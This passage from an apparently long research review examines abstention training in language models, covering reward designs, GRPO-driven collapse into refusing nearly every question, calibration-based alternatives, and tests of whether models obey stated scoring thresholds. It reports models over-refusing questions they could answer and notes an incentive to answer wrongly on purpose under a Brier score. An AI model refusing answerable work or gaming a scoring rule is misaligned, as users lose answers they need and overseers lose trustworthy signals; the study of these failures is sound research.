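| 10 | 45.3% | 5.7% | 65.6% | 4.2% | 18.6 |

Mohamadi and colleagues didn't match the two methods' coverage, but at penalties of 1 and 5 the methods answer almost the same share of problems, and Reinforced Hesitation's risk is about a point lower in each case. At a penalty of 10, Reinforced Hesitation answers many more problems with a lower risk, so unequal coverage can't explain its advantage there.

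The size of the lead at that penalty depends a lot on the answer threshold. The formula gives the best threshold only if the stated confidences are accurate, and RLCR's apparently weren't accurate enough near the top of the scale. With a threshold of 0.83 instead of the prescribed 0.91, RLCR would have scored 22.9 rather than 16.7 at a penalty of 10, reducing the lead from 18.6 to about 12.5. An engineer could choose the threshold this way, by results, on a separate set of problems.

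The confidence scores also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones in this range. Raising the cut-off from 0.83 to 0.91 withheld answers to a further 41% of the problems. Only 7.7% of those answers were wrong, compared with 6.7% of all the answers released at the lower cut-off, so the higher cut-off was hardly better than withholding answers at random.

Reinforced Hesitation therefore beat an outside threshold that used a poor estimator, much as TruthRL beat one that used token probability. Mohamadi and colleagues didn't try semantic entropy or a probe, so their result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding. The comparison is also between two differently trained models, and part of Reinforced Hesitation's advantage may come from better answers. A smaller concern is that Mohamadi and colleagues chose when to stop each training run using the same problems on which they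 report results, separately for every penalty but only once for RLCR. They acknowledge that a held-out test set would have been cleaner.

Mohamadi and colleagues give a reason to expect direct training to work better on hard problems. With perfectly accurate confidences and identical answers, the two methods would make the same decisions. But a real model has limited capacity, and training for one penalty only requires it to learn whether its chance of success is above or below a single threshold, rather than an accurate figure for every problem. It can also stop partway through its reasoning if continuing isn't worthwhile, before there is an answer to assign a confidence to. This argument is plausible for long calculations but less relevant to a birthday, which the model either recalls or doesn't. Testing it would require comparing Reinforced Hesitation with semantic entropy or a probe at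 matched coverage, on the same accuracy-trained model.

### Refusals on math and medical questions

Mohamadi and colleagues also checked directly whether the refusals fell on problems the model would have got wrong. They took the problems that a model refused in at least half of its 16 attempts and measured how well the model trained with no penalty, which almost never refuses, did on them. They used competition math and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions on which they had trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

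In the table below, the random-refusals column gives the never-refusing model's error rate on the whole set. The last column gives the highest share that any choice of refusals could reach.

| Questions | Penalty | Refused | Never-refusing model wrong | Random | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 1 | 154 of 2,538 | 65% | 11% | 100% |
| Math | 10 | 878 of 2,538 | 25% | 11% | 33% |
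| Medical | 1 | 2,020 of 4,183 | 62% | 50% | 100% |
| Medical | 5 | 3,958 of 4,183 | 52% | 50% | 53% |

On math at a penalty of 1, the model's refusals fell on problems it would have got wrong almost six times as often as random refusals would have. At a penalty of 10, the share of refusals that fell on such problems dropped to 25%, but the model refused so many problems that the highest possible share was 33%.

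On medical questions at a penalty of 1, the refusals fell on questions the model would have got wrong only modestly more often than chance. One reason may be that guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so even a model that refuses exactly the questions it doesn't know will give up some right answers. The medical model was also smaller, and the questions depend more on stored facts than on reasoning.

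At a penalty of 5, the medical refusals look almost random. The model would have got 52% of the refused questions wrong, compared with 50% of all questions. But it got 87% of the questions it answered right, while the never-refusing model was right on 50% overall. The refusals look random because the model answered only 7% of the questions, so the refused ones include nearly all of those it would have got right as well as those it would have got wrong. The model could pick out a small group of questions it was very likely to get right, but it couldn't identify most of the questions it would have answered correctly.

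Models may use different information to decide when to refuse a reasoning problem than when to refuse a question that requires recall. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 refusals from their experiment with logic puzzles and found that 59% mentioned time or effort, for example that the solution was taking too long. Another 23% said that the puzzle was too hard. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause, but the length of its reasoning is a sign of trouble that isn't visible in the question. It was especially useful here because the training cut off replies at 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) and penalized incomplete ones, so a long attempt was likely to fail even if the model could eventually have solved the puzzle. The stated reasons were much the same whether a refusal avoided an error or was for a puzzle that models trained with lower penalties often solved.

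## Why does abstention training often end in too many refusals?

A rational model would answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the answer threshold, but trained models often refuse far more than this. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent that looks things up in Wikipedia over several steps before it replies. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and a refusal a small fixed reward. With a refusal reward of 0.05, the model should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above 5%, but it refused 99.9% of the test questions and got none right.

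With no refusal reward, the same training produced a model that was right 49.3% of the time. The model that refused everything therefore earned about 0.05 points per question when it could have earned about 0.49 by answering. Reward hacking normally means getting a high score in an unintended way, so the term doesn't fit a model that scored this low, although Zhang, Fan and colleagues use it here.

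The result also depended on the starting point. A second set of runs started from a version of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 search examples from a stronger model.

| Start | Refusal reward | Right | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% |
| From scratch | 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuned first | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned first | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% |
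| Fine-tuned first | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% |

Such a small reward may have had a large effect because of how GRPO, the algorithm in these runs, calculates advantages. Before a model has learned to search, many of its groups of replies contain only wrong answers and refusals. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so in those groups a refusal gets the same advantage whether it earns 0.05 or 1. The size of the reward matters only once right answers appear in the groups, and by then the model may have stopped answering. Fine-tuning first probably helped because the groups then included right answers from the beginning.

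### How total refusal becomes stable

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that training can drive a model toward refusing everything even without GRPO's division. In their analysis, the model first chooses whether to answer, and a number *v* sets the chance *P* that it does:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*))

Suppose that answering a question has an expected score of *m*. Training then changes *v* in proportion to

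*P*(1 − *P*) × [*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)]

Inside the brackets, *m* is the push from the reward. The other term is the usual pull toward the original model, where *v* was *v*₀, and *β* sets the strength of that pull.

The factor *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that the model answers, multiplies both the reward signal and the pull toward the original model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As refusals approach 100%, both the signal and the pull become very weak, so almost nothing moves the model back toward answering.

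This alone wouldn't cause too many refusals. If every question had its own *v*, training would raise it where answering gains points on average and lower it where answering loses them, much as a rational agent would. But a model's tendency to answer is largely shared across questions. Suppose that 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 82%.

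| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −2.36 |
| Refuses everything | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | +0.15 |

The hard questions lower the model's shared tendency to answer much more than the easy ones raise it, so the model stops answering both. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from −2.36 toward 0, which looks like progress on a training chart. Che and colleagues show that the gap to zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time, so the reward keeps rising, but ever more slowly.

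The collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one prevents it in the models they analyze:

- Answering everything loses points on average, because the average chance of being right is below the threshold.
- The questions share a signal with a limited range, so the model can separate easy questions from hard ones only by slowly amplifying the differences.
- Refusing is an action that the model chooses during training, not a decision that someone makes afterwards from a confidence score.

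Strengthening the pull within its usual range wouldn't help much, because the penalty for refusing every question is limited. For a model that starts by answering each question 88% of the time, that penalty is about 2.1 times *β*. Typical values of *β* run from 0.001 to 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.11 points, while refusing everything in the example gains about 2 points.

A simulation by Che and colleagues shows that training can lead a model to refuse every question even when it has good self-knowledge. Half the questions had a 90% chance of a right answer and half had a 20% chance, and the model had an internal signal that separated the two kinds well. With a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, the best policy answers 46.9% of the questions, but the trained model answered none. Its errors fell only because it stopped answering, even though the signal was available throughout. With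 a penalty of 1, the average chance of being right (55%) was above the threshold for answering, and the same training produced the best policy.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues then tested real models on a mixture like the one in the example, with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They required the first token of each reply to be either a signal to answer or a refusal, so they could directly measure the model's chance of answering. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times and tracked 500 easy questions that weren't used in training.

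Within ten training steps, the median chance of answering these questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

When each run was repeated without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median chance of answering the easy ones stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of the original runs, the reward signal measured zero and the pull toward the original model was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

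A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed into total refusal within ten steps. It stayed there for about 6,000 steps, then recovered until the median chance of answering an easy question was back at 100%. So total refusal is not always permanent, but many training runs would end long before such a recovery.

These experiments show that collapse can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers built the mixture to satisfy their first condition, used only one family of models, and didn't test free-form refusals. Their proof also doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, in which answers and refusals share parameters.

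The first condition is probably common on hard questions. At least 33 of the models on AA-Omniscience's first leaderboard would have scored higher by refusing everything. But meeting that condition isn't enough to make training end in total refusal. In the matched comparisons described earlier, Zhang and colleagues trained models with TruthRL's ternary reward. In five of the nine cases, the starting model was wrong more than half the time, so answering everything would have lost points. After training, the models in those five cases still answered 20% to 51% of the questions.

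### When the intended penalty turns into 1

GRPO's group normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, adds a different distortion once answers become rare. Suppose a group has five replies, one answer and four abstentions, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are −4.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the answer's advantage is −2. If it is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and its advantage is +2. The division cancels the size of the penalty, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one.

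When the model answers a question less than about once per group, the effective penalty is therefore 1, and the answer threshold drops from 82% to 50%. Training then encourages answers with, say, a 60% chance of being right, although the model should refuse under the intended rule. When answers are more frequent, training discourages them again. For questions between the two thresholds, the answer rate tends to settle near one answer per group, so it depends on the group size rather than on the penalty.

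This distortion doesn't affect TruthRL, whose penalty is already 1. But if a developer raises the penalty for a medical system, the model could first refuse too much and then, on the questions it still sometimes answers, take risks that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

### Does the size of the reward control coverage?

Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using TruthRL's scheme, with the refusal reward *a* set to −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. At −1, where a refusal earns the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly on all three question sets, and further increases in *a* changed it little or inconsistently. Coverage should have fallen gradually, because raising *a* raises the answer threshold.

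In the larger comparison, *a* was −0.5, 0 or 0.5. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points across these values in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it rose from 38% to 46% as refusing became more rewarding.

Flat coverage can be harmless. If a model is almost certain to be right on half the questions and almost certain to be wrong on the rest, every threshold in between gives the same refusals. But when *a* is 0.5, the threshold is 75%, so at least 75% of the released answers should be right. In six of the nine cases, less than 75% were right, so these models answered too often for that reward. Coverage that barely changes can therefore be too low for one reward and too high for another.

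Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, where they describe the reward as a "direct control knob". They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, with "I Don't Know" as a fifth option.

| Refusal reward | Answer threshold | Granite-3.3-2B refused | Qwen-3-4B refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
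| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Qwen's refusals do rise gradually, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% between the thresholds of 37.5% and 50%, where Che and colleagues' first condition would place the jump. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions, so answering everything beats refusing at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. Qwen was right on 67.5%, which is above every threshold in the table. The pattern fits the theory, but two models and a test of only about 100 questions are too few to confirm it.

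The question format may explain much of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' result. A guess among four medical options is right a quarter of the time, so only about 10% of groups of eight guesses contain no right answer. When a model guesses at an obscure fact without options, most groups may contain no right answer. In those groups, any refusal reward above −1 has the same effect, which could explain why a reward of −0.9 worked much like a reward of 0. In TruthRL's experiments on CRAG, described earlier, refusals did rise gradually over the same three rewards that Zhang and colleagues used.

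How often a model refuses before reinforcement learning also affects how often it refuses afterward. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on math problems with a reward of −0.25 for refusing, and it never refused and got 66% right. When they fine-tuned it on "I don't know" examples before applying the same reward, it refused 81% of the problems and got 9% right. They attribute the first result to a lack of exploration, since without the fine-tuning Granite refused too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce refusing.

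A model whose refusal rate rises smoothly with the reward for refusing may still not know which questions it can answer. In another experiment, Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the medical training answers with "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. As the refusal reward rose from −0.5 to 0, Granite's refusals rose steadily from 3% to 73%, and its wrong answers fell from 58% to 14%. But 34% to 49% of the answers it still gave were right, depending on the reward, compared with 46.8% for the original model. Its errors fell almost entirely because it answered fewer questions.

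### Adapting the reward to the question

One repair is to pay less for a refusal when the model can probably answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues first estimate the chance *p* of a right answer to each question, using a model that never refuses. A refusal then earns

1 − *p*^*γ*

where *γ* is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With a *γ* of 1, answering pays when *p* is above 50%. With 0.2, their preferred setting, the threshold is about 25%. They also lower the reward when the model refuses more than the estimates predict, down to −1 if it refuses everything, which makes total refusal worse than a wrong answer.

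With the adaptive reward and a *γ* of 0.2, the model trained from scratch no longer collapsed. It refused 24.6% of the questions and answered 45.9% correctly. When the reward training followed the initial fine-tuning, the model answered 52.9% correctly, compared with 48.8% under a fixed reward of 0.20, and refused 19.2% instead of 23.9%. Its risk was slightly lower, at 34% compared with 35%. At higher refusal rates, adaptive and fixed rewards gave similar results.

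*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the estimate during training. If any reply in a group is right, a right answer gets +1, and a refusal or wrong answer gets −1. If none is right, a refusal gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1.

They designed this to avoid what they call the "abstention trap". Early in training on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, most of the groups of responses that could teach the model about refusing contained only wrong answers and refusals, so training on them always favoured refusing. With TruthRL's reward and batches of 64 questions, Llama soon refused everything and stopped learning. Refusing is the right response to a question the model can't answer, so these groups do harm only if the habit spreads to questions it can answer, through the shared tendency to refuse that Che and colleagues describe. Refusing early also keeps a model from practising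 its answers, and practice can help considerably, since training for accuracy alone raised Llama's correct answers on Natural Questions from 38.7% to 56.3%.

KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the adaptive reward. The other half use a reward that treats refusals and wrong answers alike, so groups without a right answer provide no training signal. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward. The table gives results on Natural Questions, with risk calculated from the published shares.

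| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt only | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 48% |

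KARL recovers many right answers but also produces more wrong ones. With Llama, 60% of the additional answers were right, so accuracy minus error rate rose from 23.4 to 26.0 points. With Qwen, only 43% were right, and that difference fell from 6.8 to 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that gives more credit for answering.

Part of the change comes from a lower answer threshold. If a group contains seven other attempts, KARL's reward favors answering when the chance of being right is above about 20%, rather than 50%. The first stage seems to matter more than the adaptive reward. Without the first stage, Llama got 36.0% right, 14.0% wrong and refused 50.0%, which is close to the result with TruthRL's reward. But if the first stage treated refusals as errors on every question, the model stopped refusing, and the second stage couldn't bring refusals back.

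Zhang and colleagues also trained these two models on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward. Their Llama model refused only 23% of the questions and their Qwen model 49%, compared with 54% and 83% for Gao and colleagues' models. Both groups used the same starting models, question set and reward, so other details of training probably caused much of the difference.

### Training confidence instead of refusals

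Another repair is to remove refusing from training altogether. The model answers every question and gives a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and the developer withholds answers below a threshold only when the model is in use. Che and colleagues score each reply as

*α* × correct + 1 − (correct − *c*)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is the weight on being right. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, training moves *c* in proportion to 2(*q* − *c*), which is zero only when the confidence is accurate. Since the model always answers, no shrinking chance of answering can weaken this signal.

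The reward for being right is essential because, under the Brier score alone, a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. If it has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence, its expected score is 0.79. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0% confidence, it scores 1. Che and colleagues show that an *α* above 1 removes this incentive.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already combined a reward for right answers with a Brier score. Mohamadi and colleagues compared this method, RLCR, with direct abstention training on math. Training confidence avoids the collapse, but their comparison showed that a confidence threshold is only as useful as the scores it is applied to.

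Che and colleagues trained confidence on the same kind of mixture that had made their models refuse everything. With the confidence threshold at 82%, the 1.5B model's coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%. The confidence scores came from a small classifier that read the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can state its confidence reliably in words.

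The model's accuracy also rose from 43% to 69%, so better answers may explain part of the gain. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an average Brier penalty of 0.052. A model that was right 94% of the time and always reported 94% confidence would have a penalty of about 0.056. If the published figures describe the same questions, the low penalty is almost no evidence of whether the 7B model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

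In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math with rewards for accurate confidence. On SimpleQA, the model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it got far fewer questions right. They conclude that calibration is a skill separate from accuracy. But here too, good calibration alone doesn't mean that a confidence threshold could separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

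## Do models answer less when told that errors cost more?

An experimenter can test the incentive explanation without training the model, by stating the scoring rule in the question and checking whether the model answers less as the penalty for errors rises. The model's weights stay the same, so it can't gain new self-knowledge or learn new facts, although a model that reasons before replying might reason more carefully. If the model has usable self-knowledge and responds to incentives, raising the penalty should remove its least certain answers first.

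A model could fail this test because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right, or because it has one but doesn't compare it with the threshold. It could also react to the wording of the rule, refusing because the prompt mentions refusing, whatever the penalty for errors. These failures would be less informative than success and wouldn't refute the incentive explanation, since a model that learned to guess from accuracy-based rewards might keep guessing when a prompt announces a penalty.

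The test is also stricter than the comparisons at matched coverage, which use only the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of its right answers and 92% confident in each of its wrong ones. Its scores rank every right answer above every wrong one, but it would answer every question at a threshold of 90%. A model needs calibration as well as discrimination to follow a stated threshold.

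### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. After each question, they added a rule with the threshold and the matching credit for abstaining, as in the bonus scheme described earlier. At a threshold of 0, the rule was never to abstain.

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. The table gives their scores on the equivalent penalty scale, where refusing every question scores 0. The scores at the two higher thresholds are as quoted in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026). The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

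| Model | Wrong, no rule stated | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.75 | Score at 0.9 | Wrong at 0.9, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 16% |

The last column assumes that no model gets more questions right at 0.9 than when it has to guess. On that assumption, the rule cut the errors of GPT-5 and Grok 4 by more than half, while Gemini's may hardly have changed. But at least a quarter of each model's remaining answers were wrong. A model following the rule accurately would have been wrong less than 10% of the time. All four would have scored higher at 0.75 and 0.9 by answering no questions.

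The refusals weren't random, at least at the lowest penalty. With no rule stated, accuracy minus error rate was 0.05 for GPT-5 and 0.02 for Grok 4. Stating the threshold of 0.5 raised these scores to 0.18 and 0.22, whereas withholding answers at random would have pushed them toward zero. Better answers are unlikely to explain the increase, because both models were almost equally accurate with no rule and when told to guess.

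Kalai and colleagues also had models answer each question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. With no rule stated, this check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. So about 81% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 47% of all the answers it gave without the check. With the threshold of 0.5 stated, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped the other three models too. Stating the rule had therefore not led the models to use all the information a second attempt could provide.

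In a separate run, telling GPT-5-mini never to abstain cut its refusals to 1.5% of questions, from 63.2% when the prompt gave no rule. Wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while right answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If the questions it had already answered had the same results under both prompts, about 91% of its earlier refusals had replaced wrong answers, compared with the 78% expected if it had refused at random. GPT-5-mini thus had some self-knowledge and used it by default.

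### Wording against stakes

A prompt that states a scoring rule makes two changes at once: it raises a threshold and it mentions abstention. Moon separated these changes in tests on 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of small open models, from three post-training stages each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA.

On half of these questions, Moon tested the rule of Kalai and colleagues with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, though a higher threshold should increase abstention.

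The table shows the percentage of questions refused, including two models from outside the main set.

| Model | No line, no rule | No line, 0.5 | No line, 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, 0.5 | Line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 92 |
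| Mistral-7B | 10 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

Abstention had little room to rise when 93% of questions were already refused at a threshold of 0.5. But Mistral-7B refused only half the questions at 0.5, and raising the threshold to 0.9 didn't change that. Other changes to the prompt's wording had more effect than the threshold did. At 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that gave no threshold and just told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know produced a rate of 55%.

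Even so, with the extra line, the checkpoints chose well which few questions to answer. At a threshold of 0.5 they answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right, compared with 47% when forced to answer everything. Moon compared this selection with selection by P(True), the model's own probability that its answer is true, at the same share of questions answered. P(True) did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The checkpoints therefore used some self-knowledge to decide which questions to answer, but how many they answered depended on the wording. Because they refused so often, they would have been right on about 44% of the questions they refused.

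Moon describes a related result from *I-CALM* (Zong and colleagues, 2026), which found that selective answering depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors, and that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B's coverage collapse. This seems to conflict with Moon's own finding, because the threshold in these prompts is itself a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that models react to whether abstaining earns anything, and much less to how much it earns. A rational agent wouldn't behave this way, since the two schemes are only different scales for the same choice.

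### Refusing at one threshold and answering at a higher one

Coverage alone can't show whether a model applies the threshold, so Moon also followed individual questions across thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A model that follows the rule with a fixed belief about each question should never refuse a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. For example, if a model that follows the rule declines to give someone's birthday at 0.5, it must put its chance of being right at 50% or less. If it then gives the birthday at 0.9, it must put that chance above 90%, so its belief can't have stayed fixed.

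Without the extra line, the share of questions that broke this condition ranged from 1% to 40% across checkpoints and averaged 13.5%. OLMo 3 had the highest shares. These shares aren't exactly failure rates, for two reasons. The stated threshold might change what the model believes, for instance by prompting it to try to recall the answer more carefully, and small irregularities in its decisions would also add reversals.

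The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted many replies as refusals even though they never openly declined to answer. When Moon instead counted only replies with a refusal phrase in the first sentence, the reversals rose to between 32% and 54% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints but fell to 2.3% or less for the other models, which almost never refused by this count. The inconsistency is therefore well established for OLMo 3 and less so for the rest.

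A model that refuses every question passes the check perfectly, so passing proves little. With the extra line, at most 7.6% of any checkpoint's questions broke the condition, mainly because the models refused nearly all of them at every threshold. Refusing this often would follow the rule if the models gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, but those estimates would be badly wrong. When Moon converted P(True) into a calibrated probability, using graded answers to the same set of questions, a threshold of 0.5 let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right.

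### Supplying the probability

An experimenter can tell a model its chance of being right if the model doesn't know it. For 50 questions, Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated probabilities ranged from 20% to 95%.

At 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, a model following the rule should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 20%, 40% or 95%, its decision should be the same at both thresholds. Moon measured how much more likely the model was to give its answer at 0.5 than at 0.9 in the cases where the decision should change, then subtracted the same difference for the cases where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and a model whose answers don't depend on the threshold scores 0. The average for the 12 checkpoints was 0.037.

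A model can take the threshold into account and still score low. If its willingness to answer rises gradually instead of jumping at the threshold, it may score only 0.22 with its thresholds in exactly the right places, or 0.05 if the rise is gentler still. The final version of OLMo 3 scored 0.09, and its thresholds were in the wrong places too. It became more likely than not to answer at a stated probability of 55% under the 0.5 rule and 68% under the 0.9 rule, a rise of 13 points, or about a third of the 40-point difference between the rules. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so the probe is a less clean test for them.

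Some models could compare two numbers but didn't do so when deciding whether to answer. The Tulu 3 checkpoints scored 0.30 to 0.51 when the prompt contained only a stated probability and a rule, but 0.03 to 0.05 when it included their own answer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its own answer present. But when it had to choose which questions to answer, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. So, at least in the small models, the lack of an estimate can't fully explain why they ignored the threshold.

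Moon is an independent researcher working alone, the paper is a preprint, and most of the plan fixed in advance can be verified only through Moon's own records. The models Moon tested are also much weaker than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested. On 200 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA, none of the four final checkpoints abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. In three model families in Moon's experiments, the larger model responded more to the probe, so the nearly flat response may be typical only of small models.

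### Stated confidence and actual decisions

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model responds to stated penalties, because some commercial models also ignored them in a different test. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced RiskEval, in which the prompt included a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and the models were also asked for their confidence. The questions came from school-level math, graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that most models get wrong. The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

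The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for four of the ten models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. "Decisions that fit" is the share of decisions that agree with the rule, taking the model's stated confidence at face value. Scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that refuses every question scores 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied afterwards |
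|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

GPT-5-mini did not act on its own confidence estimates. Its confidence averaged 67%, but at a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 91%. GPT-5-mini should therefore have refused most questions, yet it answered most of them. When Wang and colleagues withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, the scores of all ten models improved. They conclude that models often have usable estimates of their uncertainty but fail to act on them.

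The improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. All ten scores remained below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher than relying on the stated confidence. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, almost certainly because its confidence was so low that nearly every question went unanswered. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence was not a usable estimate of its accuracy, since the two differed by an average of 84 percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may not match a model's true internal estimate.

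GPT-5-mini also behaved differently here than on SimpleQA, where it refused to answer 63% of questions. Both the prompts and the questions differed. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, while those in Humanity's Last Exam often require reasoning. Nobody has varied the prompt and the type of question separately for this model.

Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*. As Moon describes the study, large models abstained more when an instruction raised the confidence threshold for answering, and in one model confidence caused the decision to abstain. But the models didn't apply the threshold accurately. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions, which would be correct only if its chance of being right was below 10% on nearly half of them. A model can therefore use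 its confidence to decide when to abstain and still abstain too often.

### Enforcing the threshold or training it

A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, withholding any answer whose confidence estimate falls below it. Coverage then never rises with the threshold, but the score still depends on the quality of the estimate. Moon's calibrated version of P(True) clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5, mainly by releasing more answers, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at 0.75, it scored worse than refusing every question. PopQA asks about more obscure subjects, so an estimate that corresponded to 75% accuracy on TriviaQA probably corresponded to much lower accuracy on PopQA.

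Training might instead teach a model to follow the stated threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy for each penalty, and according to Moon, a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Moon fine-tuned the final OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, with the rule stated at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model was trained to answer if the calibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

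| Threshold | In training? | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | 17% |
| 0.5 | yes | 31% |
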